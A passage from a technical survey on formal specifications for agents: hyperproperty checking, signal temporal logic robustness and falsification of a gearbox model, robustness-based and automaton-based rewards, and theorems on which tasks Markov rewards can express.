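These are the worst-case running times of the best known algorithms. For a formula about all pairs of runs, a checker can explore pairs of states, so a graph with 1,000 states becomes one with a million.

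Detecting contradictory requirements is harder in HyperLTL than in LTL, where it is decidable. No algorithm can decide for every HyperLTL formula of the form ∀…∃… whether some set of runs satisfies it.

In MDPs, even checking is undecidable for general logics of probabilistic hyperproperties. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) identifies a useful class that is easier to check. These properties compare the probabilities of events, such as whether every policy reaches two targets with the same probability. Once the policy is fixed, a checker can compute each probability separately, without combining copies of the MDP. The running time is exponential only in the number of different target sets, and is often polynomial.

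One of Gerlach and colleagues' examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin toss from a biased coin. The method is to toss twice, use the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. They let the bias vary between 59% and 61% from toss to toss. Using their program, they found that the two outcomes are no longer always equally likely, but their probabilities never differ by more than 0.1.

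### Learning policies for hyperproperties

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents on HyperLTL goals. In one example, a firefighter has to put out three fires and a medic has to rescue two victims. The two must stay close together, and the medic may not enter a burning area until the firefighter has put out the fire there. The formula requires that for every run of the firefighter there is a run of the medic that meets these conditions. The method replaces "there is a run" with a function that maps the firefighter's run to a suitable run for the medic, and the agents learn this function along with the firefighter's policy. Their reward is a robustness value, which measures by what margin the runs satisfy the formula.

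In another experiment, two agents must reach their own goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues tested the same learning algorithm with an ordinary reward, with a shield that blocks unsafe actions, and with HypRL. The table shows the average number of steps and, after the slash, collisions.

| Map | Ordinary reward | Shield | HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 / 0.19 | 17.4 / 0 | 7.6 / 0.25 |
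| Pentagon | 36.5 / 0.28 | 75.2 / 0 | 11.9 / 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 / 0.01 | 11.5 / 0 | 12.5 / 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 / 0.20 | 33.5 / 0 | 23.2 / 0 |

HypRL was much faster than the shield on three maps, but on two of them its agents still collided. The reward only penalizes collisions, even though the formula forbids them.

In *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), each agent sees only part of its surroundings. During training, a network learns to predict the other agents' paths from what one agent has observed. On one of the hardest maps in a set of StarCraft II battles, agents trained this way won up to about 60% of the time, while agents trained by the same algorithm with the usual hand-designed reward won less than 5%. The formula for this map encourages the agents to hold a narrow passage and fight from there, and the usual reward doesn't, so the tactic may account for much of the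 improvement. The formula has only "for all" quantifiers, so this result doesn't show that "there exists" quantifiers help.

In both the collision and StarCraft experiments, the runs that the formula compares belong to different agents acting at the same time. An LTL formula about their joint state could also forbid collisions. The experiments therefore show that HyperLTL can help coordinate agents, but they don't test goals such as keeping a secret, which require comparing what one agent does on different occasions.

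## An automatic gearbox: measuring by how much a temporal requirement is met

A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a run, so its truth value is the same whether the run meets the requirement narrowly or comfortably. Engineers who test control systems care about the difference, because a car that barely stays below a limit in simulation may exceed it on the road. One of their standard test cases is a simulated car with a four-speed automatic gearbox. Its inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) over time, and its outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear. A typical requirement is that the car's speed stays below 120 and the engine speed below 4,500 rpm for the first 30 seconds.

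### Signal temporal logic

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for such requirements in 2004. Its atomic propositions are thresholds on real-valued signals, such as "speed < 120", and its temporal operators have time bounds. The requirement becomes

$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(\mathit{speed} < 120 \,\land\, \mathit{rpm} < 4500).$$

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists ten STL requirements that a yearly competition for testing tools uses for this car. One is that whenever the car shifts into fourth gear during the first 30 seconds, it stays there for 2.5 seconds. Another is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first four seconds.

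An STL formula whose operators all have finite time bounds is a safety property, so it cannot express R3 (keep visiting both rooms and recharge after warnings). Expressing R3 requires infinite bounds, which STL also allows.

### The robustness value

The robustness value of a formula is a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. It follows from the structure of the formula:

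| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| x < c | c − x(t) |
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| not φ | Minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| G<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | Smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | Largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |

Suppose the speed at three moments is 90, 110 and 117. The margins for "speed < 120" are 30, 10 and 3, so "always below 120" has the value 3. The margins for "speed > 100" are −10, 10 and 17, so "eventually above 100" has the value 17. The conjunction of the two formulas has the value 3. "Eventually above 125" has the value −8, because the car misses that speed by 8 at its fastest.

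Because the value is 3, the conjunction also stays true if every speed changes by less than 3. Every margin then changes by less than 3, and so do all the minimums and maximums. If the value is exactly 0, the formula may be true or false.

R5 requires the delivery robot to keep 0.5 m from people and report the margin. In STL it is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{distance} > 0.5),$$

where the distance is to the nearest person. The value is 0.01 m if the robot's closest pass is at 0.51 m and 1.5 m if it is at 2 m. An LTL formula with the proposition "far enough away" is true in both cases.

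These margins depend on the signals' values, not on how early a deadline is met. With a ten-minute deadline, a delivery after one minute gets the same margin as a delivery after nine. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) mentions other robustness measures that count how long before the deadline an event occurs.

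### Searching for violations

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system violate a requirement. Until the search succeeds, a yes-or-no check gives the same answer for every attempt, while the robustness value shows which attempt came closest to a violation. A hill-climbing algorithm can therefore keep changing the input to lower this value. It can do this by running the simulator, without knowing the equations inside.

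*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes each input to the gearbox model with ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. The speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in that period and a robustness value of 0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness value of −0.21, which violates the requirement.

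In the 2026 competition, each tool made ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows the average number of simulations in successful attempts.

| Search method | Speed below 120 for 20 s | Stay in fourth gear for 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Never succeeded | 47.9 |
| ForeSee (tree search and hill climbing) | 472.6 (8 of 10 attempts) | 40.4 |
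| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 30.7 | 23.3 |
| GLLMPro (GPT-5 proposes inputs) | 1 | 161 |

Khandait and colleagues name no winner because no tool was best overall. GLLMPro broke the speed limit with its first input, before it had received any robustness value. Robustness values therefore did not contribute to this success, which shows GPT-5's knowledge of what a throttle does.

An experiment by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested robustness values with and without the formula they came from. When the small model GPT-5 nano received only unnamed numbers and robustness values, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to find a violation and failed in one of ten runs. When the prompt also included the formula and signal names, it needed 1.4 and never failed. With the larger GPT-5 mini, their method matched or beat the best tools of 2025 on 14 of 21 requirements. But it never violated the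 requirements for first and fourth gear within its limit of 100 simulations. Gears are whole numbers, so many different inputs give the same robustness value, which then can't guide the search.

A controller can instead choose actions that raise the same number. If a model of the system is available, the controller can plan several seconds ahead, take the first action and plan again. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) points out that a short planning horizon can produce short-sighted behaviour, while a long one takes much more computation.

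### What the minimum hides

The minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that passes one person at 0.51 m and fifty others at 2 m gets the same value for R5 as one that passes all 51 people at 0.51 m.

In a gearbox example from *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), the engine had to stay below 4,000 rpm and the car below a speed of 100 for 30 seconds. A search that minimised the robustness value found a run that broke both limits, but the value came from a single moment of high engine speed and would have been the same if the car had never exceeded the speed limit.

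The minimum also compares margins measured in different units. At a speed of 117 and 4,400 rpm, the margins for the original requirement are 3 and 100, so the value is 3, even though the engine is proportionally closer to its limit (2.2% below it, compared with 2.5% for speed). If the designer measures engine speed in thousands of rpm, its margin becomes 0.1 and determines the value instead. Even without a change of units, "speed < 120" and "speed² < 14,400" are true of the same runs, but at a speed of 117 their margins are 3 and 711.

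Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem and show how it can misdirect a search. Their example is "whenever the engine is above 4,000 rpm, the speed is above 20". The requirement's value at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 1,000 rpm the value is 3,000, whether the car is standing still or travelling at 100. Many industrial requirements likewise pair a trigger with a required response.

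Finally, the minimum is not smooth. A small change to the run affects the minimum only if it changes the value at the worst moment, and the slope jumps when a different moment becomes the worst. Each step of a gradient-based method therefore uses information about only one moment.

### Repairs and what they give up

Averaging over the run takes more moments into account, but a plain average can hide a violation. For the limit of 120, speeds of 60, 60 and 125 have margins of 60, 60 and −5, which give a positive average of about 38. One way to keep the sign correct is to average only the negative margins whenever there are any. The measure in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* responds to whole periods of violation on the gearbox, and takes 0.41 milliseconds to compute instead of 0.34. However, an average no longer guarantees anything about the worst moment.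 Speeds of 90, 110 and 117 have an average margin of 14.3, even though an increase of 3 would reach the limit. R5 concerns the closest pass, so the ordinary minimum is the right measure for it.

A smooth approximation makes gradients more useful. A common choice replaces the minimum of the margins m₁, …, mₙ by

$$-\frac{1}{k}\,\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k\,m_i}, \qquad k > 0.$$

For the margins 30, 10 and 3, this gives 2.999 with k = 1. With k = 0.1, more of the moments influence the result, but the result is −1.5, which wrongly indicates a violation. The approximation is never above the true minimum, so for "and" and "always" it can wrongly indicate a violation but never a success. The corresponding approximation of the maximum is never below the true maximum, so it can indicate success for an "or" that is false.

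The designer can remove the units by dividing each margin by its limit. The gearbox margins then become 0.025 and 0.022, and the engine margin now determines the value. But this treats 1% of one limit as equal to 1% of the other, and someone has to decide whether that is right.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the comparison. Violating either part of "always φ and ψ" violates the whole requirement, so their algorithm works on one part at a time and gives priority to the part on which it has made more relative progress. If it has lowered the value for speed from 40 to 10 and the value for rpm from 2,000 to 1,500, it has made 75% progress on speed and 25% on rpm, whatever the units. For "always φ or ψ", it tries to violate one part at moments when the other is already false. In their experiments, changing the units had almost no effect. However, the method covers only these two forms, and it guides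 a search without giving a run an overall score.

ForeSee, from the competition, handles more complex formulas by using numerical values for some parts and only true or false for the rest. This also avoids comparing quantities in different units, but the results depend on which parts get numerical values, so ForeSee needs a tree search to choose them.

### Turning graded formulas into rewards

A reinforcement learning agent could receive the robustness value as its reward, but the value is not a Markov reward. If the robot is now 2 m from the nearest person, the robustness value for R5 still depends on whether the robot was closer earlier. Including all past states in the current state solves this in principle, but in long tasks the state soon becomes too large.

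*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases rewards on changes in robustness during a run, using the same kind of difference as potential-based shaping. This signal disappears when an earlier state has fixed the minimum. For example, once the robot has passed someone at 0.2 m, keeping 2 m from everyone else cannot improve the value. The method therefore adds other reward terms, including one that still guides the agent after it has violated a safety requirement.

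Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use a graded version of LTL on finite runs. Each atomic proposition has a value from 0 to 1, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. For a pole that must stay within 0.209 radians of upright, the value of "balanced" is

$$\frac{0.209 - |\mathit{angle}|}{0.209},$$

or 0 if the pole leans further. This puts all propositions on one scale, but a pole just past the limit gets the same value as one lying flat. A program called a reward monitor stores the smallest and largest values so far, and pays out the current value of the formula at every step. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all later rewards with a fixed value of zero or less.

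They compared these monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with handcrafted rewards on 12 standard tasks. The table covers five of those tasks and shows how much of each the agents completed, averaged over training.

| Task | Handcrafted reward | Yes-or-no formula | Graded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car (drive a weak car uphill) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
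| Frozen Lake (cross ice with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt (move an object safely) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

Graded formulas did better than yes-or-no formulas on 11 tasks, though often only slightly. Handcrafted rewards were best on nine. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in small grid worlds, a graded measure such as the distance to the goal ignores obstacles and can lead the agent the wrong way.

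Giving the value as a reward at every step also changes the objective. Suppose the formula is "eventually reach the goal", and its value over three steps is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 in one run and 0, 0, 1 in another. Only the second run reaches the goal, but the first has a higher total reward.

When outcomes are random, maximising expected robustness can also favour a policy that usually violates the formula. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a robustness of 1, while another has a robustness of 10 in 30% of runs and −1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 2.3, so the agent prefers it even though it violates the formula in 70% of runs. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula instead.

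They translate the STL formula into an automaton with clocks. For example, if the agent must return to a region within one second of leaving it, each departure starts a new clock. The clocks and the automaton's state become part of the agent's state, which makes the reward Markov. Margins affect the reward only through simulated measurement noise. If the region runs from position 3 to position 5, as in their example, the agent counts as inside with probability 0.6 at position 3.1 and with probability 1 from 3.5 to 4.5. Margins above 0.5 add no further reward, so a few very good runs cannot make up for many violations.

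The highest possible return is 1, and any policy that achieves it satisfies the formula with probability 1. The number of clocks can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues cap it and give no reward for the parts of the formula that no longer fit. The guarantee still holds with the cap, but a return of 1 may be unattainable. In simulations, their agents satisfied long-horizon formulas more often than agents trained on robustness values. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also aims to cover the whole logic, with rewards based on tubes, which are time-varying regions where the signal should stay.

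Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas as triggers in a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards as the agent completes stages of a task. In a 12-by-12 grid where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, their agents had a mean reward of 0.98. The same learning algorithm without the machine had a mean of 0.20, which corresponds to one success in five training runs. The formulas in this task only concern yes-or-no facts, such as having the key, so the improvement doesn't come from graded values.

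Their cart-pole task does use real-valued signals. A cart has to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and staying there. It earns 2 points per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some agents learned to stay near A, with a total of about 800 points. The researchers described this behaviour with the formula

$$\mathsf{F}_{[100,200]}\,\mathsf{G}_{[0,300]}\,(x < 0),$$

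which is true if the cart stays left of the centre for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. They ended the episode whenever the formula became true, and all ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points.

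## Two states and two actions: tasks that no reward function expresses

Robustness values and reward machines both turn a requirement into numbers for an agent to maximise. In 2004, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

Abel and colleagues examined the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of runs of a fixed length. They consider only deterministic stationary policies and treat the discount factor as part of the environment. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses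 an ordering if the returns follow that order.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward expresses. An environment with two states and two actions is enough to show this.

### A state the agent never reaches

An agent starts in the left of two states, and action 2 keeps it there. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. Taking action 2 in both states is unacceptable, but it produces the same run because the agent never reaches the right state. The two policies therefore have the same return under every reward function, so no reward function can rank the unacceptable one lower.

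This limitation is minor because nobody watching the agent could tell which of the two policies it follows. A designer who accepts both can express the task by rewarding action 2 in the left state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that rewarding the actions a deterministic policy prescribes always makes that policy optimal. But optimality is a weaker criterion that allows ties, and here the unacceptable policy ties with the acceptable one.

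### Different actions in two states

Now suppose the agent alternates between the left and right states whichever action it takes. The task is to take a different action in each state. V₁₂ is the return of the policy that takes action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. The policies with returns V₁₂ and V₂₁ are acceptable, and those with returns V₁₁ and V₂₂ are not.

The agent's actions don't affect where it goes, so each return is the sum of two separate parts. Let xᵢ be the total discounted reward for taking action i on every visit to the left state, and yⱼ the same for action j in the right state. Then

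$$V_{12} + V_{21} = (x_1 + y_2) + (x_2 + y_1) = (x_1 + y_1) + (x_2 + y_2) = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

If both acceptable policies have a return of 10, the returns of the two unacceptable ones add up to 20. If those returns are 8 and 12, an unacceptable policy is the best of the four. If no policy exceeds 10, both unacceptable policies must also have a return of 10. So any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

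No reward function expresses this task even if the acceptable policies can have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. V₁₂ + V₂₁ would have to be greater than V₁₁ + V₂₂, but the two sums are equal. This looser criterion does make some other tasks expressible. Suppose every policy is acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both states. If the three acceptable policies had equal returns, the fourth would have the same return. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives all three a positive return and the fourth a return of 0.

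The same equation applies to the other two kinds of task. No reward function can express an ordering of policies that puts the two acceptable ones above the other two, or an ordering of two-step runs that puts "1, then 2" and "2, then 1" above "1, then 1" and "2, then 2".

The task remains inexpressible even if the actions affect where the agent goes. If both acceptable policies are optimal and reach both states, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so any combination of them is also optimal. If one acceptable policy never reaches the right-hand state, changing its action there does not change its return, as in the first counterexample.

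These results concern only some environments. In an environment with one state, a policy is just a choice of one action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho therefore overstate the theorem when they informally restate it as a claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses.

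### One direction, one corridor

Another example from Abel and colleagues is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent can start in any cell, all four directions must be optimal in every cell, so turning is optimal too. If it always starts in the same cell, its position shows which way it has been moving, so a reward function can penalise an agent to the right of that cell for turning instead of continuing right. But the reward function can't distinguish "always right" from a policy that would turn in some cell the agent never reaches.

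R6 asks the delivery robot to use the same corridor on every trip, whichever it is. Suppose the robot travels back and forth between the mail room and the offices, and chooses the north or south corridor at each end. The acceptable policies choose the same corridor at both ends. With N for north and S for south,

$$V_{NN} + V_{SS} = V_{NS} + V_{SN},$$

so no Markov reward expresses R6 when the state records only where the robot is.

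Adding the corridor of the last trip to the state solves this problem. If the robot starts in the mail room with no last trip, it can reach five states instead of two. A reward of −1 for changing corridors and 0 for every other trip then expresses R6. A robot that never changes corridors has a return of 0, whichever corridor it chose first, and any change makes the return negative. Reward machines provide this kind of memory in a general form.

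### Finding a reward function or ruling one out

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. For each policy π that it considers, it first computes how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = P_0(s,a) + \gamma\,P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots,$$

where Pₜ(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a there. The policy's expected return is then

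$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Because the values of ρ are known, "this policy is better than that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program can find rewards that satisfy many such inequalities at once, or show that no such rewards exist.

For a set of acceptable policies, the program requires all of them to have equal returns. It also requires every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state to have a return at least ε lower. It then looks for the largest possible ε. If this is positive, the rewards express the task. For the two-state task, the constraints are

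$$V_{12} = V_{21}, \qquad V_{11} + \varepsilon \le V_{12}, \qquad V_{22} + \varepsilon \le V_{12}.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁. The returns on each side have the same sum, so ε can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists.

The program can ignore the remaining unacceptable policies. From any suboptimal policy, an agent can reach an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, with a higher return after each change. On the way from an unacceptable policy to the acceptable set, it must pass through one of the policies that the program did compare, so the policy it started from can't be better than that one. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, but two acceptable policies have at most 16 neighbours that differ from one of them in a single state.

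The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of policies that the task lists. With 20 states and four actions there are more than a trillion policies, and a large share of them may satisfy a requirement such as "never enter the stairwell". A designer would have to list every policy that does, although a single formula or a penalty for entering the stairwell expresses the same requirement.

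The algorithm also works only if rewards can be any number. If rewards have to be 0 or 1, deciding whether they can produce a given set of comparisons between policies is NP-hard. The proof treats the rewards as truth values and uses the comparisons to encode a logical formula, so finding suitable rewards means finding truth values that make the formula true.

A designer can combine the constraints for several environments and look for one reward function that works in all of them, but there may be none, even if each environment has one of its own. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent moves at random from its starting state to one of two others, X or Y. The task is to take action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. In one environment, action 1 means staying and action 2 means switching between X and Y, so the agent ends up in X. In the other, the effects are reversed and it ends up in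 Y. Their proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state, so X needs the higher reward in the first environment and Y needs it in the second. Rewarding the prescribed actions instead would work in both.

### How often tasks are inexpressible

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the algorithm on them. They varied one feature at a time from a default of four states, three actions, random transitions, a discount factor of 0.95 and two policies per set.

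In nearly all settings, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew and as the policies in a set differed more from each other. The second trend occurs because, if two optimal policies differ in several states that the agent reaches, all mixtures of the two are also optimal, and a random set is unlikely to contain them all. More tasks were expressible under the looser criterion, which allows acceptable policies to have different returns.

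Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold in other environments. We also can't infer much from the shares about the goals people have in practice, since people don't choose sets of policies at random.

A second experiment used rewards designed for the small grid with a goal square and a square on fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Under both acceptable policies, the agent steers in a safe direction when it is next to the fire and relies on slipping to make progress. With the designed rewards, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour, because those rewards make other policies optimal.

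### Goals as preferences over histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal differently, as a preference between histories or between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a lottery gives each history a probability. The environment only limits which histories a policy can produce and isn't part of the goal. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery over histories is at least as good at every length from some point onwards.

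Under this definition, the first counterexample isn't a goal, because the two policies produce the same histories. The second is a goal, but it violates one of five axioms. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward expresses a goal exactly when the goal satisfies all five, provided the discount factor may vary from step to step. They also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs.

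The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose the building manager compares a fast delivery, a slow delivery and a broken parcel.

- **Completeness:** The manager can compare any two lotteries. Being indifferent between a broken parcel and ten slow deliveries is allowed, but having no view on how they compare is not.
- **Transitivity:** If the manager prefers fast to slow and slow to broken, the manager also prefers fast to broken.
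- **Independence:** Adding the same risk to both options doesn't change the preference. If the manager prefers fast to slow, a 90% chance of fast is also better than a 90% chance of slow when the other 10% is a broken parcel in both cases.
- **Continuity:** Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, the manager might be indifferent between a slow delivery and a gamble with a 98% chance of a fast delivery and a 2% chance of a broken parcel.

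These axioms are enough to assign utilities. If fast has utility 1 and broken has utility 0, then slow has utility 0.98. The manager ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

The first four axioms are also enough to define a reward for step t after history h as the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). But this reward may depend on the entire history. Adding the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible.

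### The fifth axiom

Take two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which can depend on the step but not on A or B. Stated as a preference between lotteries, with ~ for indifference and t·A for "t, then A", it is

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

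Let A be a fast delivery, B a slow one, and t a minute's wait for the lift. If γ(t) = 1, each lottery is a coin toss. In the first, the robot either waits and then delivers fast, or delivers slowly without waiting. In the second, it either waits and then delivers slowly, or delivers fast without waiting. The manager must be indifferent between the lotteries, because both have the same chance of a wait and the same chance of each delivery. If γ(t) = 0.5, the robot waits with probability two thirds in each lottery. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 10, a slow one 4, and the wait itself −1. Then "wait, then fast" is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and "wait, then slow" is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The first lottery is worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4, and the second is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4.

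With all five axioms, the utility of a history has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where r is a Markov reward. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting. A γ of 1 gives undiscounted sums, and a γ of 0 can mark the end of an episode. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the case where the discount factor has to be the same at every step.

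Bowling and colleagues also show how to compute r and γ from preferences. If one delivery is worth 7 and two in a row are worth 13.3, the second adds 6.3, which is 0.9 times 7, so γ is 0.9 for that step.

R6 violates the fifth axiom. The manager prefers each trip to use the same corridor as the last one, so the previous trip determines whether north or south is better next. Under the axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them or leave it unchanged, but it can't reverse their order, because γ(t) is never negative. If the manager's observations include the last corridor, however, changing corridors is a different kind of step from repeating one, and R6 satisfies the axiom.

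### Disputes over the first four axioms

The theorem doesn't settle whether every reasonable goal satisfies its conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question one of these conditions, completeness. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that may be incomparable, such as happiness and justice, and ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and breakfast on the same scale. Incomparability differs from indifference. If the manager were indifferent between a quieter robot and a faster one, a tiny further gain in speed would make the manager prefer the faster one, but if the two are incomparable, it may not. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that doesn't assume completeness.

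Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reject completeness for a different reason. They argue that evolution produces organisms in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that no single scale ranks them. This argument works better for evolution as a process than for agents, because a grasshopper can have complete preferences over its own life even if no scale ranks it against grass. Hamidi and Deacon say that they aren't contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

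Independence is harder to defend for goals that limit an average. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate it, and R7's limit of 5% late deliveries is an example if it applies to the average over all runs. Say option A makes 4% of deliveries late and uses 10 units of energy, while option B makes 6% late and uses 5. The manager prefers A because B breaks the limit. Each option is then mixed equally with option C, which makes no deliveries late and uses 12 units.

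| Option | Late deliveries | Energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10 | Yes |
| B | 6% | 5 | No |
| Half A, half C | 2% | 11 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 3% | 8.5 | Yes |

Both mixtures are within the limit, and the one with B uses less energy, so the preference is reversed.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that many biological drives have this form. An animal that has to gather food while keeping its risk of death below a limit isn't maximising a sum. This argument is stronger than the one about niches because it concerns the goals of a single agent. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues add that independence rules out the kind of risk-averse goals that many people show when choosing between gambles. They would keep rewards but recommend being open to other goal languages.

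In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom to allow for an outcome so bad that any chance of it is unacceptable, which leads to lexicographic goals. None of these critics rejects transitivity.

### Disputes over time and history

The fifth axiom has several alternatives. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a simpler one, memorylessness, which says that if one future is better than another, it is still better when both follow the same past. Together with the first four axioms, memorylessness implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ may be any non-negative number. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which makes every multiplier equal to 1.

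Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that if only the starting and final states of a run matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics, the run's utility is φ(final state) − φ(starting state) for some function φ. One number per state is therefore enough to specify an achievement goal of this kind.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a constant discount factor excludes some rational preferences. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Pitis assigns values to several routes, including 100 for staying on the low path and 0 for staying on the middle one. A three-state model with γ = 0.9 that fits the other routes gives the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Every other constant γ below 1 also reverses it. Pitis therefore lets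 the discount factor vary and even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run.

The problem affects only suboptimal policies. If preferences satisfy Pitis's seven axioms and have an optimal policy, then for any constant γ below 1, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal and gives it the right value. But the reward may rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, which matters for an agent that never finds the optimal one.

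Goals that each satisfy the fifth axiom can violate it when combined. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns.

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
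|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But an agent that re-evaluates its options each day faces the same choice tomorrow and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. The fifth axiom fails because "play once, then work" is better than "work" at the start but worse after a first step of play (3.18 against 3.20). As before, the remedy is to add memory to the state. Pitis proposes a method that needs one extra parameter for each objective.

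Pitis also doubts that histories are the right things to compare. Suppose a robot drove past an open stairwell and didn't fall in. Anyone judging that run has to decide whether to count the risk or only the outcome, and they can't decide that from the history alone. R4, which requires a way back to the charger, raises the same difficulty.

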